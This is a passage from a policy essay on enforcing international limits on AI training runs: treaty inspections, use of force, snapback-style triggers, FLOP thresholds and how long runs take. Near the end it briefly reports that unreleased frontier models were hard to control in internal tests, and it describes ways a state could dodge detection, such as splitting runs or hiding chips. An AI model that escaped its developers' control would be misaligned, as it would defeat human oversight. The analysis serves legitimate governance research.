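Scher and colleagues justify this arrangement partly by its speed. They hope that deadlines of hours and days are short enough for members to wait for a ruling before they use force. But they accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it considers necessary for its own security, and they would rather regulate such actions openly than leave them implicit. They also expect an explicit threat to deter cheating better than an implicit one. MIRI's *Summary* adds that the agreement is meant to avert military conflict by giving frightened governments other options.

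A practical reason to treat inspection and force differently is that inspections require the host government's cooperation and missile strikes don't. A rule that let other governments order an inspection in China would achieve little if China refused to obey it. The draft also provides sources of information besides challenge inspections. Large declared data centres would be under continuous monitoring, and the United States and China would each run an independent verification effort. The veto over inspections therefore matters most for sites that a government has hidden.

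However, those are the sites where an attack is most likely to be a mistake, and the need for speed doesn't justify making them hard to inspect. The government in the earlier example thinks a run is 30% likely to be dangerous, and expects to lose $210 billion by attacking and $360 billion by doing nothing. An inspection that reliably settled the question in time would avoid both losses, so it would be worth up to $210 billion to that government. If the suspected state vetoes the inspection, the government will prefer to attack, even though the run is probably harmless.

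A government that vetoes an inspection may make an attack on itself more likely. Suppose a government hiding a dangerous project would veto an inspection 90% of the time, and an innocent one would do so 30% of the time to protect military or commercial secrets. If its rivals had put the probability of a dangerous project at 30%, a veto would triple the odds and raise that probability to 56%. They might then bomb a state that was only protecting its secrets.

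A defender of the draft could reply that the suspected state will foresee this. If it knows that others may attack without a vote, it has a strong reason to let the inspectors in. Voeten makes a similar argument about the Security Council, that a credible threat to act alone changes what others will accept. The reply seems plausible for a small state with a few thousand hidden chips, but much less so for the United States or China. Neither is likely to believe that the other would bomb it and risk nuclear war over a refused visit, though a threat of covert sabotage would be more credible.

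### Self-defence

Scher and colleagues also appeal to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. They argue that a superintelligence would endanger every state, and that the scale and speed of the threat may require action before anyone has built one.

Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a state may strike first when an attack is imminent, but bombing a computer because it may produce a dangerous model in several months goes well beyond this. Israel claimed self-defence on similar grounds in 1981 after it destroyed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack.

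The legal basis for action is somewhat better against the agreement's own members, because a state that signs Article XII accepts in advance that others may act against its prohibited projects. Lawyers would still dispute how far a treaty can authorise future attacks. The draft also permits action against states that never signed and so have not consented.

Scher and colleagues cite precedents including the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025. These cases show that governments use force against weapons programmes they fear, but not that the law allows it. None of the targets had nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues caution that precedent shows only that something can be done, not that it will work.

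The political argument is stronger than the legal one. If a government was convinced that a rival was weeks away from a system that would kill everyone, it would not wait for the Council, whatever the treaty required. Article XII would then have little effect on whether it attacked, but the duties to spare civilians and to stop once the threat had passed might limit the damage. The provision is more dangerous in doubtful cases, where a government that might have hesitated can point to a treaty that allows it to attack.

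### Making inspection easier

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, does without the inspection veto. Its 15-member Council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. Eight votes are enough to approve a challenge inspection, so neither the United States nor China can block one alone. The Director-General's emergency changes also last thirty days, but a majority can then extend them.

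Even that version lets any single member take Protective Actions, so a bombing needs the support of only one government while an inspection needs eight. It may also be harder to negotiate, because the United States and China would have to submit to a majority they do not control. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by starting with two members.

A smaller change would be to bar a suspected Council member from voting on an inspection of its own territory. Because the Council has only two members, the accuser would then decide alone. The draft already limits that power by capping challenge inspections at 20 a year in any one state and letting the inspected state approve the inspectors. Alternatively, the Council could let the Director-General decide, without the usual veto. He can already change what counts as a violation, and deciding whether to look for one is arguably a smaller power.

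Members could require a second government to confirm the evidence from its own sources before anyone uses force, at least when there are days to spare. This wouldn't stop a desperate state, but it would protect against one intelligence service's mistake and take far less time than a vote of the whole coalition.

No voting rule can force a nuclear-armed state to admit inspectors. But a state without a veto can keep them out only by refusing openly, which would break the agreement.

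## Automatic triggers agreed in advance

A coalition can agree in advance to act if a certain event occurs, such as a rival refusing to admit inspectors. This is meant to be as fast as delegating authority, without leaving the decision to one person. In practice, somebody still has to confirm that the event occurred, and much of the choice passes to that person.

### The parts of a trigger

Members have to settle five things before a trigger can work.

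| Part | What members have to settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What starts the response | The rival trains a model with more than 10^24 FLOP |
| Standard of proof | How sure they must be | Two intelligence services with separate sources put the run above the limit |
| Certifier | Who declares that the evidence meets the standard | The head of the coalition's technical body |
| Response | What follows, and how soon | Members stop chip exports after ten days |
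| Way to stop it | Who can halt or end the response | Seven of the ten governments can cancel it, and it ends if the rival admits inspectors |

The standard of proof can matter as much as the limit. Suppose analysts estimate a run at 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP but could be wrong by a factor of two, so the true figure lies between 7.5 × 10^23 and 3 × 10^24. Members could probably act if they required only a likely breach, but not if they required certainty.

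Certifying that a trigger has been met still requires judgement, so the process remains open to political pressure. A government that dislikes the response can no longer vote against it, but it can question the evidence, object to the choice of certifier or press the certifier to wait. When the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2025, 11 members abstained on what was formally a question of fact. Chips that automatically reported their own use would make operations easier to count, but someone would still have to decide whether an odd reading came from a breach or a faulty sensor.

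### How snapback turned the veto around

The best real example of a trigger comes from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions through Resolution 2231. Western governments worried that Russia or China would veto new sanctions if Iran later broke the deal. The negotiators solved this with a mechanism known as snapback, which changed the question the Council would vote on.

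1. A state that takes part in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by Iran.
2. The notification starts a thirty-day clock.
3. Before the thirty days are up, the Council votes on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted.
4. If that resolution fails, the old sanctions return at the end of the thirty days without any further decision.

A Russian or Chinese veto was useless under this procedure, because it could only block a resolution that Russia and China wanted to pass. The United States, Britain or France could each veto continued relief and so guarantee that the sanctions returned. Their return was harder to stop than a response under an ordinary reversed veto, where a large enough majority can always cancel the response.

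Any participant that believed Iran had broken the deal could certify the violation itself, without anyone else's agreement. Britain's representative told the Council in 2025 that the process required only a notification, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*.

Governments could still argue about who was entitled to complain. The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, two years after it had left the Iran nuclear deal, on the ground that Resolution 2231 still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the other 14 Security Council members rejected this, and the Council took no action. Washington declared the UN sanctions restored anyway, but almost no other government treated them as in force.

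Russia and China voted for Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted unanimously. They may have accepted the loss of their veto more readily because snapback could only restore sanctions they had approved before 2015. A coalition could do the same with AI chips by lifting export controls on a state that admits inspectors, with an agreement that the same controls return thirty days after a complaint. A trigger that restores old controls would probably be easier to negotiate than one that imposes new penalties.

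### Thirty days in 2025

The Algemeiner's *UN Security Council Decides Not to Lift Iran Sanctions* (2025) reports that on 28 August 2025 Britain, France and Germany started the countdown to restoring UN sanctions on Iran. France's representative said that Iran had exceeded all the nuclear deal's limits and restricted inspections. China's representative blamed the United States, which had abandoned the deal first and left Iran without the promised economic benefits. Israel and the United States had also bombed Iranian nuclear sites that June.

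The three European governments offered to extend Resolution 2231 if Iran resumed cooperation with the IAEA, addressed concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations. The deadline seems to have had some effect, since on 9 September Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo that, according to Russia, covered all of Iran's nuclear facilities, including those attacked in June. France replied that Iran had still not been open about the location of about 450 kilograms of enriched uranium.

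On 19 September the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four of the nine votes it needed, with nine against and two abstentions. If the Council had voted under its normal procedure on whether to impose sanctions, the nine governments that voted against would have had just enough votes to pass the resolution, but Russia or China could have vetoed it. Reversing the question therefore probably changed the outcome. The nine might not all have voted for new sanctions, since several also called for more diplomacy.

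A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month extension to allow more time for talks. The proposal failed, again with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September.

Resolution 2231 and its snapback mechanism were due to expire on 18 October. Snapback took thirty days, so the Europeans had to start it by the middle of September or give up the option for good. An expiry date protects members from powers that nobody can withdraw, but it can also push them to use a trigger while they still have it. A coalition could reduce this pressure by pausing the countdown to expiry while negotiations continue.

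### Sanctions that Russia and China do not recognise

Russia's representative told the Council on 26 September, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." Iran's foreign minister called any revival of the sanctions "null and void". Britain's representative said the UN Charter obliged every member state to comply. Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* reports that a year later Russia argued that Resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Council no longer had any basis to discuss the matter.

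The sanctions freeze Iranian assets abroad, stop arms deals and penalise work on ballistic missiles. They remained in effect in September 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). Snapback also restored a Security Council committee to oversee the sanctions and authorised a panel of experts to monitor them, but the experts Secretary-General António Guterres proposed for the panel were never approved.

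On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council. The next day Russia and China opposed a push to reactivate the sanctions committee (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). On 17 September they vetoed an American proposal to extend the expert panel's mandate for a year, although 11 of the Council's 15 members voted for it. The American representative said the experts would have exposed prohibited cooperation between Iran and its partners.

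Snapback made the return of sanctions automatic, but the appointments and renewals needed to enforce them still went through the Council's usual procedures, where Russia and China could obstruct them. An AI coalition should therefore agree on the monitors, their budget and their term of office when it agrees on the trigger. France said it would study other ways to enforce the sanctions. One option is a monitoring team of willing states, like the one formed after Russia vetoed UN monitoring of North Korea in 2024.

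The renewed sanctions have not brought Iran back into compliance. Inspectors have been unable to verify its stock of enriched uranium since the attacks of June 2025. It is hard to tell how much the sanctions might have achieved in peacetime, because the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again five months after the sanctions were reimposed.

For an AI coalition, sanctions would also be slow. In the March example, a thirty-day clock would use 30 of the 36 days available for a decision. Banning chip exports after that would not stop the training run, because the rival already has its 100,000 chips. The threat of a ban has to influence the rival before it begins the project, or at least before it buys the chips.

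### The EU's reversed majority

The EU adopted a milder trigger in 2011, during the euro crisis. Countries that use the euro must normally keep their budget deficits below 3% of gross domestic product (GDP). Before then, penalties needed a qualified majority of finance ministers, who were reluctant to punish one another. In 2003, for example, the ministers put the proceedings against France and Germany on hold.

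Under the 2011 rules, once ministers have found that a government failed to act on its deficit, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, recommends a fine. The fine takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects it within ten days. The government therefore needs the support of a qualified majority to escape a fine, whereas before it needed only a blocking minority.

The Commission came closest to using this power in 2016. In July the ministers found that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action. The normal fine was 0.2% of GDP, or about €2 billion for Spain, but the Commission recommended a fine of zero for both countries, citing the difficult economic environment and their reforms. The ministers let the recommendation stand. From 2011 to 2024 no euro country paid a fine for an excessive deficit.

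The reversed majority made it harder for ministers to block a fine, but the Commission still had to propose one. The threat alone may have persuaded some governments to cut their deficits. Most deficits fell during the 2010s, but the economic recovery would have reduced them anyway.

Snapback worked as a trigger because three governments that wanted sanctions could start the process themselves. The EU's fines depended on a single body that preferred to avoid a confrontation. An AI coalition that lets any member certify a breach will probably act too often, for the reasons Bostrom and colleagues gave, but if it relies on a cautious official, it may never act. The coalition could instead let any two members start the process, provided their evidence comes from separate sources.

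### FLOP limits and a presumption about intent

The most precise trigger proposed for AI is a breach of the limits in the 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of those above 10^22. For further training of models that predate the agreement, the limit would be 10^23 FLOP. Developers have already published the weights of many of these models, so governments can't prevent people from using them, but they could still prevent major modifications.

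Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit the number of operations, which is easier to define and count. The lower limit corresponds to about a week of computation on 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists are unlikely to exceed the limit by accident.

They also argue that numerical limits prevent disputes over interpretation, and cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear weapon tests with yields above 150 kilotons. But the treaty shows that governments can agree on a number and still disagree about the measurement. In the 1980s the US government said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit, while many seismologists thought the US method overestimated Soviet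 yields. The treaty entered into force only in 1990, after the two governments had agreed on better verification.

The draft presumes that an unauthorised breach aims at superintelligence, so members have to establish only how large the run was and whether anyone had authorised it. They don't have to prove what the developers meant to build, which would be very hard from outside.

The presumption could lead to harmless projects being treated as dangerous. Suppose a meteorological institute trains a weather model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP without asking for permission. Under the draft, the institute is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, and there is no explicit procedure for rebutting this. The presumption is fairly reasonable within the agreement, because the technical body can exempt safe projects such as medical technology or self-driving cars, and an honest developer can apply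 for an exemption. A state outside the agreement has no obvious way to obtain one.

The draft attaches few automatic responses to breaches of its limits. A member that discovers a run above the limits must report and halt it, and the run may resume only with the technical body's approval. Sanctions and force require a decision by the Executive Council or, under Article XII, by a single member.

### Set penalties from a coalition of middle powers

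A proposal from late 2025 comes closer to a complete trigger. Its proponents want middle powers (states that can't seriously compete with the United States and China in AI) to restrain both countries. They assume neither superpower will join at first. Coalition members would control exports of AI hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from nonmembers. They would also agree on a series of red lines for AI research, with a set penalty for crossing each one.

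The penalties rise with the danger of the research, from stricter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases members could claim a right of self-defence. All members would apply each penalty "in unison", so that an outsider could predict the response and would have to spread any retaliation across the whole group.

The agreement would take effect once its signatories accounted for at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. Until then, a government could sign without taking on most of its burdens or provoking a superpower alone. The EU and India together would just about meet both conditions, with roughly 21% of GDP at market exchange rates and 23% of population.

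One critic of the proposal objected that the United States could press members one by one, making an early exit attractive to each, instead of confronting the whole group. In the critic's example, persuading India to leave would cut the coalition's share of world population to about 6%. A proponent conceded that the first version of the plan did not address this and suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. He added that members would need to be deeply convinced that superintelligence threatens them, since a superpower could easily buy off governments with weaker motives.

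The second part of this reply is more convincing than the first. Governments have to be willing to impose penalties for defection, and once a large member has left, the rest have less power to do so. A government convinced that superintelligence could destroy its country would be much harder to bribe. But if enough governments were convinced of this, the coalition would need automatic penalties less to keep its members in line.

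Current laws in these countries offer little to build on. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined rules on general-purpose AI, which includes the large models discussed here. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. The prohibitions covered what people do with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so enforcement usually has to wait for harm. A red line for training needs to cover what a system can do and be enforceable before harm occurs.

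Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI models had the power to act on their results. This matters more for certification than for chip embargoes, because governments can impose embargoes under existing export laws, but few members would have an experienced domestic agency to check a claim that a rival had crossed a line.

### The dispute over red lines

Many critics doubt that AI development contains any event clear enough to serve as a red line. Most of them wrote in response to MAIM, the theory of deterrence by sabotage. In nuclear deterrence, a government knows it must respond when missiles are on their way. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, see nothing comparable in AI. A rival can use salami slicing, which means advancing in many small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack.

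David Abecassis argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that a useful red line has to lie on every path to the danger, and that other states must be able to see when someone crosses it. He doubts that fully automated AI research, the line Hendrycks has suggested, meets the second condition. AI will speed up research gradually, and by the time a fleet of AI researchers is at work, very little time may remain.

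Abecassis also finds the proposal circular. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but a state can't credibly threaten to punish a breach it can't detect, and it may need the inspections to detect one. He therefore prefers earlier lines that are easier to monitor, such as chip production and the concentration of chips in data centres, although these would delay some benefits of advanced AI.

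Physical signs can mislead too. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), imagines American analysts who notice China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. Analysts who watch chips can also make the opposite mistake and miss a better algorithm. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors.

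Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a huge fleet of AIs designing its successors without human help would clearly warrant disruption. They cite projections that such a process would take months to years to produce superintelligence. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, also expects the process to be slow enough for a rival to notice and respond. If the line turns out to be too late, Hendrycks and Khoja think the same inspections would help states enforce earlier ones.

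They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without defining how destructive it would have to be. No rival has taken down the US power grid to find out. Laws often rely on deliberately vague words such as "reasonable", and states can clarify their expectations through continuing talks. (The power grid is weak evidence, since rivals may have had other reasons to leave it alone.)

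Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that a vague threat can deter, but their argument applies to a state that will judge the facts when the time comes. An automatic trigger has to work without that judgement. Vagueness is also riskier inside a coalition. If ten governments promise to respond to "fully automated AI research", each may have a different idea of what it has promised, and they will discover this only in the crisis. They could use a vague condition like this as a reason to hold an emergency vote, and reserve automatic responses for events that inspectors or customs officers can check.

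That favours the earlier lines Abecassis recommends, along with open acts such as expelling inspectors. These events are easier to prove, but they are weaker evidence of how dangerous a project is. The coalition will therefore act against more harmless projects, so it should attach milder responses to these triggers.

### Twenty suspicious events a year

A small error rate can produce frequent mistakes if the coalition applies its trigger many times. Suppose monitors report 20 suspicious events a year, all of them harmless, and the trigger wrongly treats 2% of such events as breaches. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistaken action in a year is

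1 − 0.98^20 = 33%.

Over five years, with 100 events, it rises to 87%.

| False alarms per event | Chance of a mistake in one year | Chance in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 33% | 87% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.2% | 4% | 18% |

The last row shows that the error rate would fall from 2% to 0.2% if a second service, checking against its own sources, caught nine out of ten false alarms.

The formula applies to votes as well as triggers. With nine independent members and a six-vote rule, the coalition acts against about 0.3% of harmless runs, so in a year with 20 such runs it has a 6% chance of making at least one mistake. But triggers make it easier to handle many events, because nobody has to call a meeting for each one.

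Members might accept a 33% risk of triggering export controls by mistake, since they can apologise for suspending chip deliveries and compensate the buyer. A missile strike should not follow automatically from a trigger with an error rate anywhere near 2%.

### Runs just below the limit

A rival can also stay just below a published limit. If the coalition responds at 10^24 FLOP, the rival can train at 9 × 10^23 and get a model that is nearly as capable. The draft by Scher and colleagues reduces this problem among its members, since American and Chinese inspectors must approve every run above 10^22. An outsider has no such inspectors, so the coalition must rely on estimates that may not distinguish a run just below the limit from one just above it.

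A rival might also split its training into pieces by training a model with slightly less than 10^22 FLOP, stopping, and later continuing from the saved copy. Just over 100 such pieces would add up to 10^24 FLOP. The draft has no explicit rule for adding them together, although inspectors would surely object if they noticed. Its limit on unmonitored chips is a better defence, because the whole sequence would take about two years on the largest cluster that members may keep outside monitored sites, which is equal to 16 H100s.

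The coalition could reduce the incentive to stay just below a limit by raising its response in steps. For instance, it might demand an inspection at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, suspend chip exports at 10^24 and call an emergency vote on sabotage at 10^25. A rival that stopped just short of one step would gain only a slightly milder response. Keeping the exact limits secret would also make them harder to exploit, but it would weaken deterrence and prevent outsiders from telling whether the coalition was applying its rules fairly.

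### Limits that better algorithms overtake

A fixed limit on computation becomes weaker as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling to a third each year, then in a little over four years a run of 10^22 FLOP will achieve what takes 10^24 now. Developers would then need no approval to reach the capability level that the draft bans today.

Progress can also come in jumps. According to the 2024 study behind that estimate, the transformer, the design used in today's large language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. Another such invention could make the limits obsolete with little warning. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that makes AI training more efficient, and let the Director-General lower the limits immediately in an emergency. Neither measure would help much if a state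 outside the agreement made the discovery and kept it secret.

Members could also agree that the limit will fall to a third each year unless they vote to keep it. Starting from 10^24 FLOP, it would be 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 3.7 × 10^22 after three. Members would then not have to negotiate each reduction, which governments with large AI industries might resist.

But a lower limit catches more ordinary projects, such as weather models and research on new drugs. The monitors would have more runs to check, some of them too small to recognise from satellite images or electricity use. If the number of suspicious events rose from 20 to 60 a year and the error rate stayed at 2%, the chance of at least one mistaken action in a year would rise from 33% to 70%.

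## How much warning a training run gives

A rival with 16 AI chips needs years to pass a limit of 10^24 FLOP, but one with 100,000 can pass it in a working day. A coalition that relies on such a limit has to know how many chips the rival has and how fast they work, because these determine how long members have to react.

### From operations to days

The length of a training run in seconds is

duration = total FLOP / (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation).

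A chip's utilisation is the share of its top speed that it reaches in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Scher and colleagues put the top speed of an H100 at 990 trillion operations a second. At 40% utilisation, a thousand H100s perform 3.96 × 10^17 operations a second and reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days.

| H100 chips | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
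|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 292 days |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 29 days |

The rival in the March example needs only 116 days to perform 10^27 FLOP with 100,000 chips, because its chips are about 2.5 times as fast in practice as the H100s in the table.

The figures in the table are for chips that all work on a single run without breakdowns, using 16-bit numbers. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, so they expect 16 chips to reach 10^24 FLOP in two years instead of five. The formula leaves out the experiments before a run and any further training after it.

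### How long developers actually train

The largest runs have taken about three months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 95 days, using 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 89 days in 2024, and xAI's Grok 3 took 90 days in early 2025. Grok 3 used 17 times as much computation as GPT-4 in slightly less time, so developers have mostly used their additional chips to make runs bigger rather than shorter.

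According to Epoch AI, the length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Epoch expects this growth to stop at around nine months, because a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later with faster chips and better algorithms. Its central estimate is that frontier runs will reach that length in 2027. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* argues that two assumptions in the model behind this limit are false, although most of the limits the model produces are consistent with the lengths of past runs.

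Developers choose to train for three months, however, and could now train much faster. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* put the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. The largest training run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026 was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the whole of Colossus 2 could repeat that run in ten days and GPT-4's in ten hours. A year earlier, Lee (2025) had calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that a Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 GPT-4-sized runs in a month.

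A rival that expects sabotage has a reason to use this speed. With a million H100s, it could train for one week instead of 29 days and reach 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, about a quarter of the computation in the longer run. Since the computation behind frontier models has been growing fivefold a year, the smaller run would put it about ten months behind. Some governments would accept that delay to finish before anyone could stop them, so a coalition that threatens long runs may encourage rivals to shorten theirs.

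### Two timelines

Whether these training runs last long enough for a coalition to act depends on its procedure. Suppose somebody detects a run on its first day and the members agree at every step.

In one timeline, the rival is outside the coalition, and the members review targets as NATO did over Kosovo. They take 60 days to attribute the project and judge the danger, as in the March example. Political leaders then take two weeks to approve the targets, and the hackers need 20 days to prepare, so the coalition stops the run on day 94.

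In the other, the run takes place in a state that has joined the 2025 draft agreement, and the members follow its deadlines.

| Event | Latest day |
|---|---|
| The suspected state acknowledges the concern (36 hours) | 1.5 |
| It provides clarification (5 days) | 5 |
| It admits inspectors (24 hours after the Executive Council calls for an inspection) | 6 |
| The inspectors report and the Council finds a violation (assumed: 4 days) | 10 |
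| The state switches off the chips | 10 |
| If it refuses, other members finish preparing sabotage (20 days) | 30 |

This is close to the best case, since the Council has to call for the inspection on the day it receives an unsatisfactory answer.

| Run | Length | Outsider, stopped on day 94 | Member complies on day 10 | Member refuses, stopped on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP on 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | Run ends first | Run ends first | Run ends first |
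| 10^24 on 10,000 H100s | 3 days | Run ends first | Run ends first | Run ends first |
| 10^24 on 1,000, or 10^27 on a million | 29 days | Run ends first | Coalition in time | Run ends first |
| Grok 3 | 90 days | Run ends first | Coalition in time | Coalition in time |
| The March example | 116 days | Coalition in time | Coalition in time | Coalition in time |

The seven-hour run ends more than a day before the suspected state has to acknowledge the complaint. The sabotage is ready about a day after the 29-day runs end.

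Some of these results would change if the hackers started preparing on the first day. The coalition could then stop the outsider on day 74, before a run as long as Grok 3's would finish, and the member that refuses on day 20, before the 29-day runs would finish. No amount of overlap would let the coalition stop a three-day run in time.

Late detection would take away much of this warning. If the intelligence services first notice the run in the March example on its fiftieth day, 66 days remain. That is still enough time for the draft's procedure but not for the Kosovo procedure, even with early preparation.

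The timelines also treat sabotage as a single event that ends the project. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, Abecassis mentions tabletop exercises in which teams playing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects. The attacks slowed development, but he had not yet seen even missile strikes halt it. A coalition might therefore have to attack several times during one training run.

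### Large sites are easy to find

Members can begin work before a training run starts, because the data centre is visible long before then. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that a site drawing a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, takes about two years to build. Epoch AI, a small research group, tracks such sites with satellite images and building permits, and can forecast their size more than a year ahead. It expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. Governments can also watch orders for chips and electrical transformers.

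Scher and colleagues consider sites with more than 100,000 H100s hard to hide and think intelligence services could probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. One H100 uses about as much electricity as an average American home, so a large site needs substations and transmission lines, and it gives off heat that satellites can detect. A government could bury the lines, but the digging would be visible. Putting the chips inside an aluminium smelter, which already uses that much power, might hide them better, and Scher and colleagues would send inspectors to smelters too.

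The clusters that are hardest to find are also slow. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s needs a month to reach 10^24 FLOP and 80 years to reach 10^27. The most dangerous sites are much faster. The coalition can see a site with a million H100s for two years during construction, but once it's running, it can pass the lower limit of 10^24 FLOP in under an hour.

A rival could also divide a run among several sites. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, the developers of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 trained them across multiple clusters. An analyst looking for one enormous building could miss such a run, and a coalition that disabled one site might only slow it.

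### What the chips are doing

Most large data centres are not training a frontier model at any given moment. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced American developers, including OpenAI, together probably used less than half. These developers also use many of their chips to serve customers. Very large training runs are also too common to be a warning in themselves. Grok 3 was the first known model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

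With the algorithms of 2025, training requires chips to exchange far more data with one another than inference (the ordinary use of a finished model) does, so an inspector who can measure the traffic between chips has a good chance of telling the two apart. This is much harder from outside the site. Power use, heat and the site's network connections provide some clues, but Scher and colleagues think reasonable assurance would probably require some combination of inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and monitoring devices on the chips. They expect devices that could withstand tampering by a government to take two to five years to develop.

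Without access, an intelligence service would need an informant on the staff or a way into the company's computers. Arnold warns in AI Frontiers that a rival government could spread false information to make its progress look slower than it is. A coalition that believed this would start its 60 days of attribution and judgement too late.

Developers can change their training plans without any visible sign. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, disclosed that it had delayed training its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic moved pretraining, the first and usually largest part of training, from November to January at the earliest. It wanted more time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, according to a passage that StanislavKrym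 (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued during the delay, so satellites would probably have shown busy data centres with or without pretraining. Outsiders learned the dates because Amodei published them, which a rival that feared sabotage would not do.

### When stopping the run no longer helps

A finished model is easy to move. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second can send abroad in under half an hour. Destroying the data centre after that would deprive the rival of chips but not of the model. Action may come too late even before the run ends, because a copy saved late in training may be nearly as capable as the final version.

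Developers can also make a model considerably more capable after the main run by training it further on particular tasks or connecting it to tools and other programs. Abecassis points out that even they cannot entirely foresee the results. A developer with 10,000 H100s would reach the 2025 draft's limit on further training, 10^23 FLOP, in seven hours. A coalition that had judged a model harmless in March might face a dangerous version in April, without any large new run to detect.

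A model can be ready without being released, so it would be a mistake to wait for a release as the sign. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it was heavily using an unreleased model, which it called Model 2, internally for programming and producing data, and that it had no plans to release it. Model 2's improvement over its predecessor was smaller than the jump earlier in the year.

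By November, unreleased models were causing more alarm. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported, drawing on more than two dozen sources, that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models, which had been hard to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, but Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. If the danger is loss of control, the warning time can therefore run out while the public knows only the older models.

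*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes one measure that would lengthen the warning a little. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. The pause is voluntary and helps a coalition only if somebody tells its members when training has finished.

Even a successful attack may gain a coalition little time if other developers are close behind. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the best model with public weights matched the hacking abilities that the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier. A coalition that stops one project may have to make the same decision about the next one within a year.

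### If AI speeds up AI research

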